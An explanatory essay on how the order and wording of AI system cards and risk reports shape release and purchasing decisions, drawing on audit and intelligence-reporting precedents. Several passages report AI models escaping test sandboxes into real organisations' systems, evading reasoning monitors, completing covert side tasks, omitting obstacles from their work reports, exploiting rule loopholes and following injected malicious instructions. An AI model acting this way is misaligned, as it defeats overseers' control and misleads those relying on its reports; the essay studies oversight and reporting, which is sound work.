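# How the ordering and framing of AI safety evaluation reports affects deployment decisions

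## Safety evaluation reports and the release decisions they inform

A safety evaluation report presents an AI model's safety test results to people who decide on its release or use. The tests examine, for example, how often the model gives harmful answers, how easily users can get round its restrictions and whether it deceives the people it works for. They also include dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, such as with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, usually publish a report with each major release, and outside testers often contribute findings.

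People still have to decide what to do with test results. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) treats safety evaluations as tools for a decision-maker and uses the example of deciding whether to allow deployment of a system that might let programmers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The evaluator starts from that decision, works out how an attack would go, identifies the abilities the model would need, and sets the level at which those abilities become dangerous. Several developers have set such levels in advance, which they call capability thresholds, and have said they will either add safeguards to a model that reaches one or not release it.

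Someone has to judge whether a model's evaluation scores put it over a risk threshold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that experts have little consensus on how to interpret evaluation results or use them in decisions. To meet its minimum requirement, developers need only state what they concluded about the model's capability and risk, and briefly how that affects their actions. Without an agreed way to interpret the scores, readers are plausibly more influenced by where and how a report presents them.

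### Four kinds of document

The oldest of these documents is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record of its intended uses, test results and limits. The record was meant for seven kinds of reader, including machine-learning engineers, policymakers, organisations choosing a product and people affected by the model's outputs. The template opens with the model's maker, version and intended use. Test results come seventh of nine sections, and caveats and recommendations come last.

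A system card is longer. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, defines it as a description of how a whole AI system, often several models working together, performs a task. Frontier developers now use the name for the document that their own staff write and publish with a release, covering tests, safeguards and risk judgments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to more than seventy pages. Not all developers use the same name, though. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) list OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as publishers of system cards, while Microsoft puts similar material in "transparency notes" and Google favours model cards. They warn that the lack of a standard format will confuse buyers who try to compare products.

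A risk report draws on evaluations and safeguards to make a case for how high the overall risk is. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to publishing a risk report every three to six months rather than with each new model. Each report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. In-house experts draft it, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, then receive the report with the internal feedback, while the public receives a version with some redactions.

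A capability report goes to people inside the company before a model is released. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a process in which staff prepare one report on what a model can do and another on how its safeguards work. Outsiders mostly learn of the findings through the system card.

### Who decides before release, and who reads afterwards

Before release, a safety evaluation report has few readers, and they can see unpublished results and question the people who ran the tests. At OpenAI, according to its *Preparedness Framework*, these readers are an internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards; the company's leadership, which accepts or rejects the recommendations; and a board committee, which oversees the process. They choose between a full release, a release limited to certain customers or features, a release with added safeguards, and a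 delay.

OpenAI took several of those options with a single model in 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of its two capability thresholds for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in one form of training and a hold on the largest planned run, which it attributed partly to a separate security incident. On September 1, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* and said that the model required stronger safeguards. It published the system card on September 3 and released Astra. OpenAI pulled another planned release later that month, and GPT-6.1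 was likely to be late as a result, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*.

OpenAI attributes the August steps to test results and expert assessments. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the same executives would have acted differently if the report had been arranged another way.

After release, more people read the report, but most of them see only the public version. Business customers decide whether to buy the product and what to use it for. According to *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), a customer's compliance and governance teams can use documentation to check a proposed use against company policy and the law. Sidhpurwala's team think the section on limitations and known biases is perhaps the most useful part for these buyers, because it shows them where to add their own checks. Regulators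 decide whether to ask for more information, investigate or restrict a product. Developers now write for regulators directly. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Journalists don't make release decisions, but many people learn about a report only through them. When Astra came out, Fadilpašić (2026) covered it under a headline that began *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* and continued with "releases it anyway". Someone who read only the headline would have learned about the danger and the release, but not the safeguards.

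Both groups of readers are short of time and often of expertise. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that deployment decisions increasingly happen under time pressure and that AI now helps to write the supporting documents. A polished system card may therefore no longer prove that anyone at the company understands the risks. They propose that the decision-maker should have to explain the safety argument, make predictions from it and challenge it, and should write down what they do not understand. They have designed tests of these abilities but have not yet given them to real decision-makers.

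The gap in technical expertise is wider for government readers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a workshop at which British regulators from several industries described a shortage of technical staff, and recommends different versions of the safety argument for technical reviewers, regulators and the public. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Brooks, Huang and Mace, 2024) recommends short, plain-language cards for policymakers. Adding detail may not help, because highly technical results with little context can leave decision-makers less sure what to do, according to *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026). Many readers therefore probably rely on the summary and whatever stands out, though this evidence does not show that they make bad decisions as a result.

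### How presentation can change a judgment

Psychologists have names for the ways in which presentation can move a judgment while the facts stay the same.

Anchoring is the tendency of later estimates to shift toward the first number or judgment a person sees. A buyer who sees a used car advertised at $12,000 tends to offer more than one who sees the same car at $9,000, even if both suspect that the seller chose the price arbitrarily. In a safety evaluation report, the likely anchor is the headline score, the figure or label that a reader sees first and is most likely to remember.

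A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts differently. A petrol station can describe the same prices as a discount for cash or a surcharge for cards, and drivers like the discount but resent the surcharge. Evaluators could likewise report that an AI model "refused 98% of harmful requests" or that it "complied with one harmful request in fifty".

An order effect is a change in judgment caused by the sequence in which the same evidence is presented. Suppose an estate agent shows one couple a house's sunny garden before its damp cellar, and shows another couple the cellar first. If the couples form different opinions of the house because of the sequence, that is an order effect. Primacy gives more weight to the first items, as when an interviewer overlooks a weak half hour because the candidate was charming for the first five minutes. Recency gives more weight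 to the last items, as when a manager writing a yearly appraisal in December mostly remembers November. Because primacy and recency have opposite effects, a report's author needs to know more than that order matters to decide where to put the bad news.

### What practitioners say about scores and decisions

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Three worked in policy, eight in research and eight on products, including a nurse and a venture capitalist. The interviewers asked how these people chose benchmarks, what they used them for and what risks they saw in relying on them.

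Everyone used benchmarks to compare models with one another. A low score could stop a model from being deployed, but a high score did not guarantee deployment. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. In academic research, a better score was often enough to count as success. People in product and policy work wanted to know whether the model was good enough in absolute terms, so they turned to their own tests, trial users or experts. One research scientist in a product role got nervous when colleagues called a model ready to launch based on a benchmark.

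The interviewees also had trouble interpreting scores. One engineer described legal benchmarks on which models score between 70 and 80%, which looks poor to someone who expects 95% but rather impressive once they know that humans get 60%. Several interviewees therefore wanted a human result next to the model's.

The finding about low and high scores is plausible but thinly supported. Hardy's team sorted 521 passages from the transcripts by theme and labeled only three as describing decisions to use or not use a model based on benchmark results. One software developer told them he had never seen anyone "launch or not launch" because of a benchmark, which fits poorly with the general pattern. The sample was small, mostly male and partly recruited through personal contacts, and people may describe their own decisions as more careful than they were.

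The pattern also doesn't transfer neatly to dangerous-capability evaluations, where a high score is bad. By analogy, a high danger score should be able to stop a release, and a low one should not be enough to permit it. Company practice is different. Astra reached OpenAI's top threshold for cybersecurity and was still released, with stronger safeguards. Capability thresholds also exist partly so that models below them can go ahead without the extra protections, so a low danger score counts for more in permitting a release than a high benchmark score did for Hardy's interviewees.

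### The missing experiment

Interviews cannot show whether the same people would have decided differently if the same results had been laid out another way. To test this, researchers would have to give comparable decision-makers different versions of one report and record their decisions. No one appears to have published such an experiment using a frontier AI safety report and a release decision.

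The closest evidence comes from *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), a study of 235 people: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each participant read a short illustrated card about one hypothetical supermarket system and a fuller report about another. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout and the other read number plates in the car park. After reading each document, participants wrote an email for or against the system. Two of the researchers then scored each email out of five for how well it used the information to justify its recommendation, without knowing which document it was based on.

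Compliance experts did clearly better with the card, averaging 3.59 against 2.31 with the report and finishing in about seven and a half minutes instead of ten. The other groups showed similar gains. This is good evidence that a short document helps people to argue a case quickly. But the researchers set out to measure the quality of the email, the reasons for that quality, speed, ease of use and preference, not whether the format pushed people towards yes or no. The card also differed from the report in length, wording and graphics, so the result cannot be attributed to the order of the findings. The study also used the case of a supermarket camera, which is very different from a model that might help with a cyberattack.

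Other studies of model cards measured understanding, trust and preference, but no release depended on their results. Bogucka's team describe an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found short model cards easier to understand than long ones, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading them. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues watched and interviewed 30 people as they worked through standard and interactive cards. One expert wanted the card to "tell me what to look at". Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, tried two card layouts on users and asked which sections mattered most to them.

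The gap has practical causes. Frontier releases are few, and each involves a different model. A handful of executives and directors make the decisions using confidential material, and no company has an obvious reason to give half of them a rearranged report.

The effects of presentation are easier to study in medicine, auditing and finance than in AI release decisions, because researchers can give the same case to many doctors, auditors or investors and change only how it is presented. Like people deciding whether to release an AI model, a doctor reading the abstract of a drug trial, an auditor working through a client's evidence and an investor reading a company's results all make consequential judgments from technical material, often in a hurry. The drug's sponsor and the company's management also have an interest in a favourable reading, as an AI developer does.

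Participants in such experiments usually judge an invented case alone and in one sitting. A release committee, by contrast, can argue for weeks, call in the testers and order another evaluation, all of which could remove the effect of a badly placed paragraph. But presentation could also matter more for AI than in these experiments, because auditors work to long-established standards of evidence and AI evaluators do not yet have any. The experiments are probably a closer match for readers of the public version, since a procurement officer or a reporter often works alone, from the document, on a deadline.

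## How developers' system cards order and word their findings

People who work from the public version of a report read its findings in an order the company chose. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, writes that system cards give internal evidence "a public sequence". Developers have not settled on a standard order. Within eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI moved its assessment of catastrophic risks from near the back of its system card to near the front.

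### From two pages to two hundred

Mitchell and colleagues designed their nine-part template with models such as a detector of smiling faces in mind. It follows the order of a scientific paper, with methods before results. Between the intended use and the scores, it covers the factors that could change the model's performance, such as the skin type of the people in a photograph, then the choice of metrics, the test data and the training data. A part on ethical considerations comes between the scores and the closing caveats. The part on intended use also lists unsuitable uses, so one warning appears early. Mitchell's team took this idea partly from the warning labels on food and toys. The template has no place for an overall verdict, because the team expected organisations to compare models and decide for themselves.

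Caveats left to the end do little harm in a document of one or two pages, but current system cards are far longer. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards for *Model cards...collect 'em all?* and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours' reading. Anthropic's were the longest on average. Bike4Mind's archive entry *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* lists Anthropic's June 2026 card at 319 pages. Its September successor is shorter, with a contents list that ends at page 210.

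Most readers of a long system card need a short summary at the front, and OpenAI's early solution was a scorecard. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, staff rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The highest category rating became the overall rating. OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium overall in 2024 because of persuasion, although it rated the model low in the other three categories. The ratings came with a decision rule, an advance commitment about which results lead to which action. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or lower.

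In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the two lower ratings. It now reports in its cards whether a model has reached the High or Critical threshold in each category, based on what the model can do, not the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Readers who learned the old scale could easily misread the new one. OpenAI would have had to stop developing a model rated Critical with safeguards in place under the 2024 rules, but in 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra and two GPT-6.2 models with a Critical rating for cybersecurity. Readers also learn less about weaker models, since two models can differ substantially and both fall below High.

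### Where recent cards put the verdict

The table lists the main sections of three cards from the second half of 2026. "Alignment" covers tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and "monitorability" covers how well overseers can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions.

| Order | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1) | GPT-6 Astra (September 3) | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November 17) |
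|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Executive summary | Safety overview | Safety overview |
| 2 | Catastrophic risks | Training data and internal deployment | Training data and internal deployment |
| 3 | Cybersecurity | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, health and factual errors | Catastrophic risks and safeguards |
| 4 | Harmful requests and agent safety | Alignment | Model safety and behaviour |
| 5 | Alignment | Monitorability | Alignment and monitorability |
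| 6 | Model welfare | Catastrophic risks | |
| 7 | Capabilities | | |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model under two names. Fable is the public version, with extra safeguards, and Mythos is a less restricted version for vetted users. The four-page executive summary opens with praise for the model's coding and problem-solving, and the risk verdicts follow on the same page. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The detailed results on these weapons begin on page 19.

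Each of the summary's first three pages includes an unfavorable finding. On the first page, the paragraph on catastrophic risk ends with a worse rating for misalignment, the risk that a model will act against its developers' intentions. According to the second page, Mythos 5.1 cooperates with human misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. According to the third, the model exploited a weakness in an outside tester's sandbox, a sealed test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rates that incident as low severity.

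Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no deliberate underperformance and no long-term deception. A paragraph later, at the end of the alignment summary, it reports that the model is among the most capable it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If it is, the favourable monitoring result is somewhat less reliable, but readers have to make that connection themselves.

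OpenAI's overview for GPT-6.2 is blunter. It opens with seven highlights, most of them unwelcome, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The models are OpenAI's most capable yet at cybersecurity tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model the company has released after finding that it met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Both models more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on their work. Astra also showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for openly admitting the self-improvement rating.

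Mowshowitz also objects to a milder highlight, that both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. GPT-6 Astra already seemed "pretty misaligned" to Mowshowitz, who expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow, so similar scores would mean falling behind on alignment. The objection is reasonable, because a comparison with the previous model shows whether alignment has worsened, but not whether it was acceptable to begin with.

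Between September and November, OpenAI moved the catastrophic-risk assessment toward the front of its system cards. In the September card for GPT-6 Astra, the section on catastrophic risks began on page 71. A reader who stopped after 20 pages would have read about jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its restrictions), health advice and factual errors, but would not have reached that section. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October 7, still put ordinary model safety first. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November 17, put the catastrophic-risk assessment directly after the introductory material and opened it with the verdicts.

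The two companies' verdicts both come early, but they are hard to compare because OpenAI's "Critical" describes a capability, while Anthropic's "low" describes the risk that remains after safeguards. The body of the Fable 5.1 card calls the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "low, but still not negligible" because of Anthropic's protections. Two equally dangerous models with equally good safeguards could therefore carry labels that sound like opposites, and a buyer comparing the two first pages could easily conclude that one company has released a far more dangerous model than the other.

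Google DeepMind splits its reporting between documents. In November 2025, it published a short model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate report on tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks. The card keeps fairly close to the 2018 order, describing the model and its data first and covering safety towards the end. Readers have to open the separate report for the evidence on severe risks.

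Anthropic orders its risk reports differently from its system cards. In its *Risk Report* (2026), many headings are conclusions, such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". The executive summary presents the findings on page 9, but in the misalignment chapter the limitations (from page 67) come before the overall assessment (page 71).

### How a verdict changes from one card to the next

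In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It says it changed the rating because "recent incident disclosures" about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations made it less certain, and it refers readers to the August risk report.

The summary does not describe the incidents. They probably include the three that Anthropic described on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In each, a Claude model reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Someone who reads only the summary learns that a rating moved by one step, on a verbal scale that readers may interpret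 differently, but does not learn that AI models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's overall assessment "remains" that the risk is low. This is accurate, since the rating had not changed since August, but a reader who starts with this card sees a stable rating and does not learn that it had recently worsened.

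Over the same three weeks, a more important piece of context disappeared from Anthropic's reporting on influence operations. The test scores how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and used simulated people as targets. In the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic rates a similar version of the new model as more capable than Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. The passage does not mention the threshold, so the comparison with Mythos 5.1 sounds reassuring only to readers who have not seen the earlier card.

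### From the evidence to the summary

Shortening a finding can make it less favourable. In the Fable 5.1 summary, Anthropic states that it judges the model to have the lower of its two levels of chemical and biological capability, the one concerning known weapons. On page 15, Anthropic says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this level, and explains that it has "conservatively treated" earlier, less capable models as if they had. The summary presents a precaution as a finding, which makes the model sound more dangerous than the evidence shows.

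The evidence was mixed. Anthropic asked experts to rate, from 0 to 4, how much the model helped them develop catastrophic scenarios. The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. The executive summary omits these numbers and the chemists' disagreement.

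The summary omits another finding from the same tests, which matters to a different group of readers. On page 21, Anthropic reports that the model offered optimistic plans and assured users that practical obstacles were not a problem until someone challenged it. Reviewers found calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and dose figures that were guesses. Users tended to carry such errors forward unless they knew how to question the model.

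An unreliable assistant is less useful to an attacker, so this finding is fairly good news in an assessment of weapons risk, but it is a serious warning for a biotechnology company that plans to use the model for research. Anthropic reports it among the weapons tests, where such a buyer has little reason to look. In the summary, the buyer will instead find that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of Anthropic's internal and partner benchmarks in the life sciences.

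The warning needs some qualification because participants generally used an earlier version of the model without safeguards, and Anthropic thinks the problems may be more pronounced in that version. But Anthropic also saw some of the problems in Mythos 5.1 itself and reports similar gaps in earlier models. Those findings would have been enough to justify a sentence in the summary's paragraph on capabilities.

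### From the summary to the launch

Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 card on September 22, 2026, the day it released the model. The executive summary describes tests of the model as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself in the company's coding tool and while operating a computer. The testers left off the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of the models compared, but it also "refused malicious requests at the lowest rate".

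This statement is prominent and fairly candid. Anthropic gives the test condition, which partly excuses the result because the product's safeguards may stop requests that the model alone would accept. It also puts the two results in one sentence, so readers can see the likely trade-off between helping security professionals and refusing attackers. But the sentence gives a ranking without rates. Opus 5.5 could have come last by one percentage point or by thirty, and a customer deciding whether to add its own checks would need to know which.

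The opening highlights of Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), omit the finding. They feature the automated behavioural audit, a large set of simulated scenarios that Anthropic calls its most comprehensive alignment test, on which Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far. They also say that the model is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse, but that "it still has limits", and refer readers to the system card.

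Both results can be true because they come from different tests. In the agent tests, the model refused fewer malicious requests than any other model compared. Readers could still wrongly infer from its record audit score that it is also good at refusing such requests, because Anthropic's report on the same audit in the Fable 5.1 card includes a section on cooperation with misuse.

A similar thing happened with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The announcement describes Opus 5.5 as more resistant to it than Opus 5. In the card, Anthropic reports similar or better results on every such test, but then adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. The highlights include the improvement but omit the qualification.

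The limits of outside testing also became harder to see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested its capabilities on five tasks (METR, 2026). It asked only whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds and did not assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

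Anthropic reports in the executive summary that external testing was "consistent with" its judgment about AI research. The announcement names METR as one of the evaluators that tested the model before release but does not describe what METR tested. The next sentence is about the alignment audit, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that METR had checked the model's alignment.

Trade press coverage was narrower still. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, led with benchmarks and price. The article's short description, which may appear in search results and link previews, mentions safety only to say that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure in the audit. The press had picked up the favourable alignment result but not the refusal result in the system card.

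OpenAI's launch posts also put product features before safety. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* places "Safety and alignment" sixth of seven headings, after professional documents, computer use and coding, and just before pricing. The system card opens with seven highlights, but the top of the post has no equivalent.

Developers can also describe the same finding differently in a system card and a launch announcement. In an earlier review, *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz compared Anthropic's two accounts of that model's behaviour in a customer-service test. The model was supposed to refuse certain booking changes, but it found a way round the rules. In the model card, Anthropic called this "loophole exploitation", noted that it had lowered the model's score, and reported that more explicit instructions stopped it. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that the benchmark had "technically" counted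 the behaviour as a failure and presented it as the kind of "creative problem solving" that testers liked. An airline that read only the post might see the behaviour as a reason to buy the model and not know to tighten its instructions.

A short public version can keep more of the detail. On its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its system cards in plain language, Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 could access the answers to programming tasks, for instance in a newer version of the software. The testers measured how often it used such an answer without telling the user. In a few sentences, the entry explains the set-up and why it matters, compares the model with two others and cites the section of the card that holds the details. Another entry reports that Sonnet 5.5 stuck to its beliefs less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5. But both entries, like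 the sentence about refusals in the Opus 5.5 card, rank the models without giving the rates.

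## The case for putting the verdict first

Campsie, Hall and Wisdom put the reading time of a system card at about two hours, so a buyer comparing four models would need a full working day for the cards alone. Many will run out of time and decide anyway. Those who stop before the testers' conclusion have to make up their own from what they have read. That could easily happen with the GPT-6 Astra card, where the section on catastrophic risks came near the end.

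The testers are in a better position than the report's readers to draw the conclusion, because they know which tests broke down, which results surprised them and which scores mean very little. A reader can't work that out in twenty minutes. Stating a conclusion also commits the testers to it. If they only list scores, nobody can show later that they misjudged the risk, because they never said how high they thought it was.

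All this assumes that people read for the conclusion and skip the rest. Auditors have dealt with readers like that for years.

### How the audit opinion moved to the front

An auditor checks a company's accounts and writes a short report for its shareholders, with a conclusion called the opinion. A clean opinion means the accounts give a fair picture in all important respects. A modified opinion means the auditor has a reservation, thinks the accounts are wrong, or could not get enough evidence to decide.

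The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the order of auditors' reports in a standard called ISA 700. Until the board revised the standard, the opinion came near the end. *Improving the Auditor's Report*, an IAASB consultation from June 2012, includes an example of the old format. It first names the accounts, then covers the managers' responsibility for preparing them, the auditor's responsibility for checking them, and what an audit involves. The opinion comes after five paragraphs of nearly all standard wording.

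People tend to expect more of an audit than it can deliver, especially in detecting fraud, and the profession had put the explanations before the opinion to correct that expectation. This didn't work very well. The IAASB's *Enhancing the Value of Auditor Reporting* (2011) cites academic research in which readers saw little value in anything except the opinion. Gray, Turner and colleagues (2011) held focus groups with finance chiefs, bankers, analysts, amateur investors and auditors. Users typically regarded the report as boilerplate and didn't read it, but they did check whether the opinion was clean and whether one of the four biggest firms had done the audit.

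Investors, though, mostly asked for more information and did not lead the call to move the opinion. In a survey by the CFA Institute (2010), an association of investment professionals, 72% of respondents called the auditor's report important to their analysis, but one complained that it had become too "boiler-plate" to be very useful. The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, heard much the same when it consulted more than 80 people, including investors, company managers and auditors. Its *Statement on Auditor's Reporting Model Outreach Efforts*, from March 2011, sorts the investors' requests into five areas, such as what the auditor did and what the auditor found, and none of them is about the order of the report.

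According to the IAASB's 2012 consultation, regulators in particular wanted the auditor's opinion to be more prominent. Investors had more influence on what followed it. Some wanted findings specific to the company, so the board proposed putting those before the standard paragraphs on responsibilities. Investors also wanted to be able to compare reports, which is hard if every auditor chooses a different order.

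The IAASB's *Reporting on Audited Financial Statements* (2015) recounts that the board changed its mind twice before settling the order of the audit report. In 2012 it proposed to fix the order of the whole report, with the opinion first. After objections, its 2013 draft left the order open so that countries could suit their own readers. Some wanted to describe the auditor's responsibilities first, to help people understand the opinion. Respondents to the draft then complained that reports might lose all consistency, and said that at least the opinion should always come first because it mattered so much to users.

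In September 2014, all 17 members present at the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) voted for the final version of ISA 700 (Revised), its standard for auditors' reports. The standard requires the opinion to come first and a section called "Basis for Opinion" to come second, unless national law prescribes another layout. Auditors can arrange the remaining sections as they like. The rule took effect for accounting periods ending on or after December 15, 2016. The IAASB's *Narrow Scope Amendments to ISA 700 (Revised) and ISA 260 (Revised)* keeps "Basis for Opinion" in second place for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2024.

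The section that must follow the opinion was a partial concession to people who wanted context. For a clean opinion, it names the standards the auditor followed and states that the auditor was independent and had sufficient evidence. For a modified opinion, it explains what went wrong. The old rules required that explanation immediately before the opinion. Since the reform, shareholders learn that there is a problem before they read what it is.

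The board wanted to make reports more informative, to put the part people used where they would see it, and to keep reports recognisable across countries. The reform also added a section on the most significant matters in each audit. But the board was acting on what readers said they valued, which is not evidence that they make better decisions when the opinion comes first, and only experiments that vary the opinion's position could show that.

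The precedent is weaker for AI in two ways. A developer writing a system card judges its own model, whereas an auditor judges someone else's accounts. A clean audit opinion also has an agreed meaning, because accountants share a set of rules for what counts as a fair picture. AI developers have no such rules, so "low risk" can mean different things at different companies. The argument from reading time, however, is much stronger for AI. Anyone could find the opinion in an old audit report within a minute, even if it was near the end, but finding the verdict in a 200-page system card can take longer.

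### Key judgments and the confidence behind them

Intelligence agencies face a problem closer to that of AI evaluators, because they have to make uncertain judgments about threats for busy officials. The most formal US intelligence product is the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment of a major question. It includes a short list of conclusions, called key judgments, which officials can read without the full text. Treverton (2013) recalls in *The 2007 NIE on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* that for a time in the 1990s the list was called the "president's summary", on the theory that even if the president didn't read it, assistant secretaries might think they should.

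The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to put "a clear main analytic message up front" (*Analytic Standards*, 2015). Analysts who reach several judgments must draw one main message from all of them. They must also acknowledge important contrary information and explain how their view has changed since the last assessment. They may not avoid a hard judgment for fear of being wrong.

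Analysts have to express two kinds of uncertainty about a major judgment. One is likelihood, or how probable the event is, which the ODNI standards divide into seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5%) to "almost certain" (95 to 99%). The other is confidence, or how well supported the judgment is, given the sources, the reasoning and the gaps in information. A weather forecaster could give a 50% chance of rain after studying excellent satellite data or after glancing out of the window, but the first forecast would deserve more confidence.

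Getting officials to understand this has been difficult. The National Intelligence University (2024) traces the requirement to a 2004 law, passed after the September 11 attacks and a mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The first version of the standards, in 2007, required analysts to give a confidence level but did not define the term, so agencies used different criteria. Sentences that contained both a likelihood and a confidence level confused senior officials, and the standards have banned such sentences since 2015. Agencies were still rewriting their guidance in 2018, and many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

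The 2007 estimate on Iran shows how an accurate opening judgment can still mislead. The 140-page document's key judgments began with the finding, held with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. A footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" did not include Iran's declared uranium enrichment. The next judgment was that Iran was at least keeping open the option of building a weapon.

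President Bush released the key judgments within days, and hardly anyone noticed the footnote or the second judgment. Iran's president called the estimate a "great victory". Bush wrote that momentum for new sanctions faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese. Yet the sanctions were aimed at enrichment, which was continuing, and the key judgments never explained that the supply of enriched uranium would determine how soon Iran could build a bomb.

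Treverton thinks the finding itself was sound, and intelligence chiefs were still repeating it in 2012. The agency heads had put it first because it was the biggest change from their previous assessment. But policymakers wanted to know how worried they should be about Iran's nuclear activities as a whole, and the opening line addressed a narrower question. Treverton suggests that the estimate could have covered both civil and military activities. Failing that, he thinks the key judgments should have opened with a prominent warning that they did not cover the civil programme. He also advises writing key judgments as if the public will see them.

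An AI developer could make the same mistake by opening a report with a correct, reassuring verdict on biological weapons when the model's main danger is its skill at hacking.

### What the first page of a safety report would contain

Together, the audit and intelligence rules suggest four items for the first page of a safety evaluation report. The examples below are for an imaginary model that is good at finding security flaws.

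| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision sought | Approve a general release, with filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks |
| Risk judgment | With the filters on, the model is very unlikely to enable an unskilled person to break into a well-defended company |
| Confidence | Moderate. Two outside teams reached the same view, but each had only a week with the model |
| Finding most likely to overturn the judgment | One tester got past the filters in four hours. The developer has changed them, but nobody has repeated the test |

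The report names the decision first because the same evidence can justify one release and not another. Results that support giving the model to fifty vetted security firms may not support giving it to everyone. Naming the decision also makes it harder for writers to address the wrong question, as happened with the Iran estimate. In the public version, the developer has already decided, so the first line would state the decision and its conditions. A hospital or bank would still have to decide whether the model suits its own purposes.

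The risk judgment needs a more precise scale than the intelligence agencies use. Their lowest band runs from 1 to 5%, and a 5% chance of a catastrophe would be alarming.

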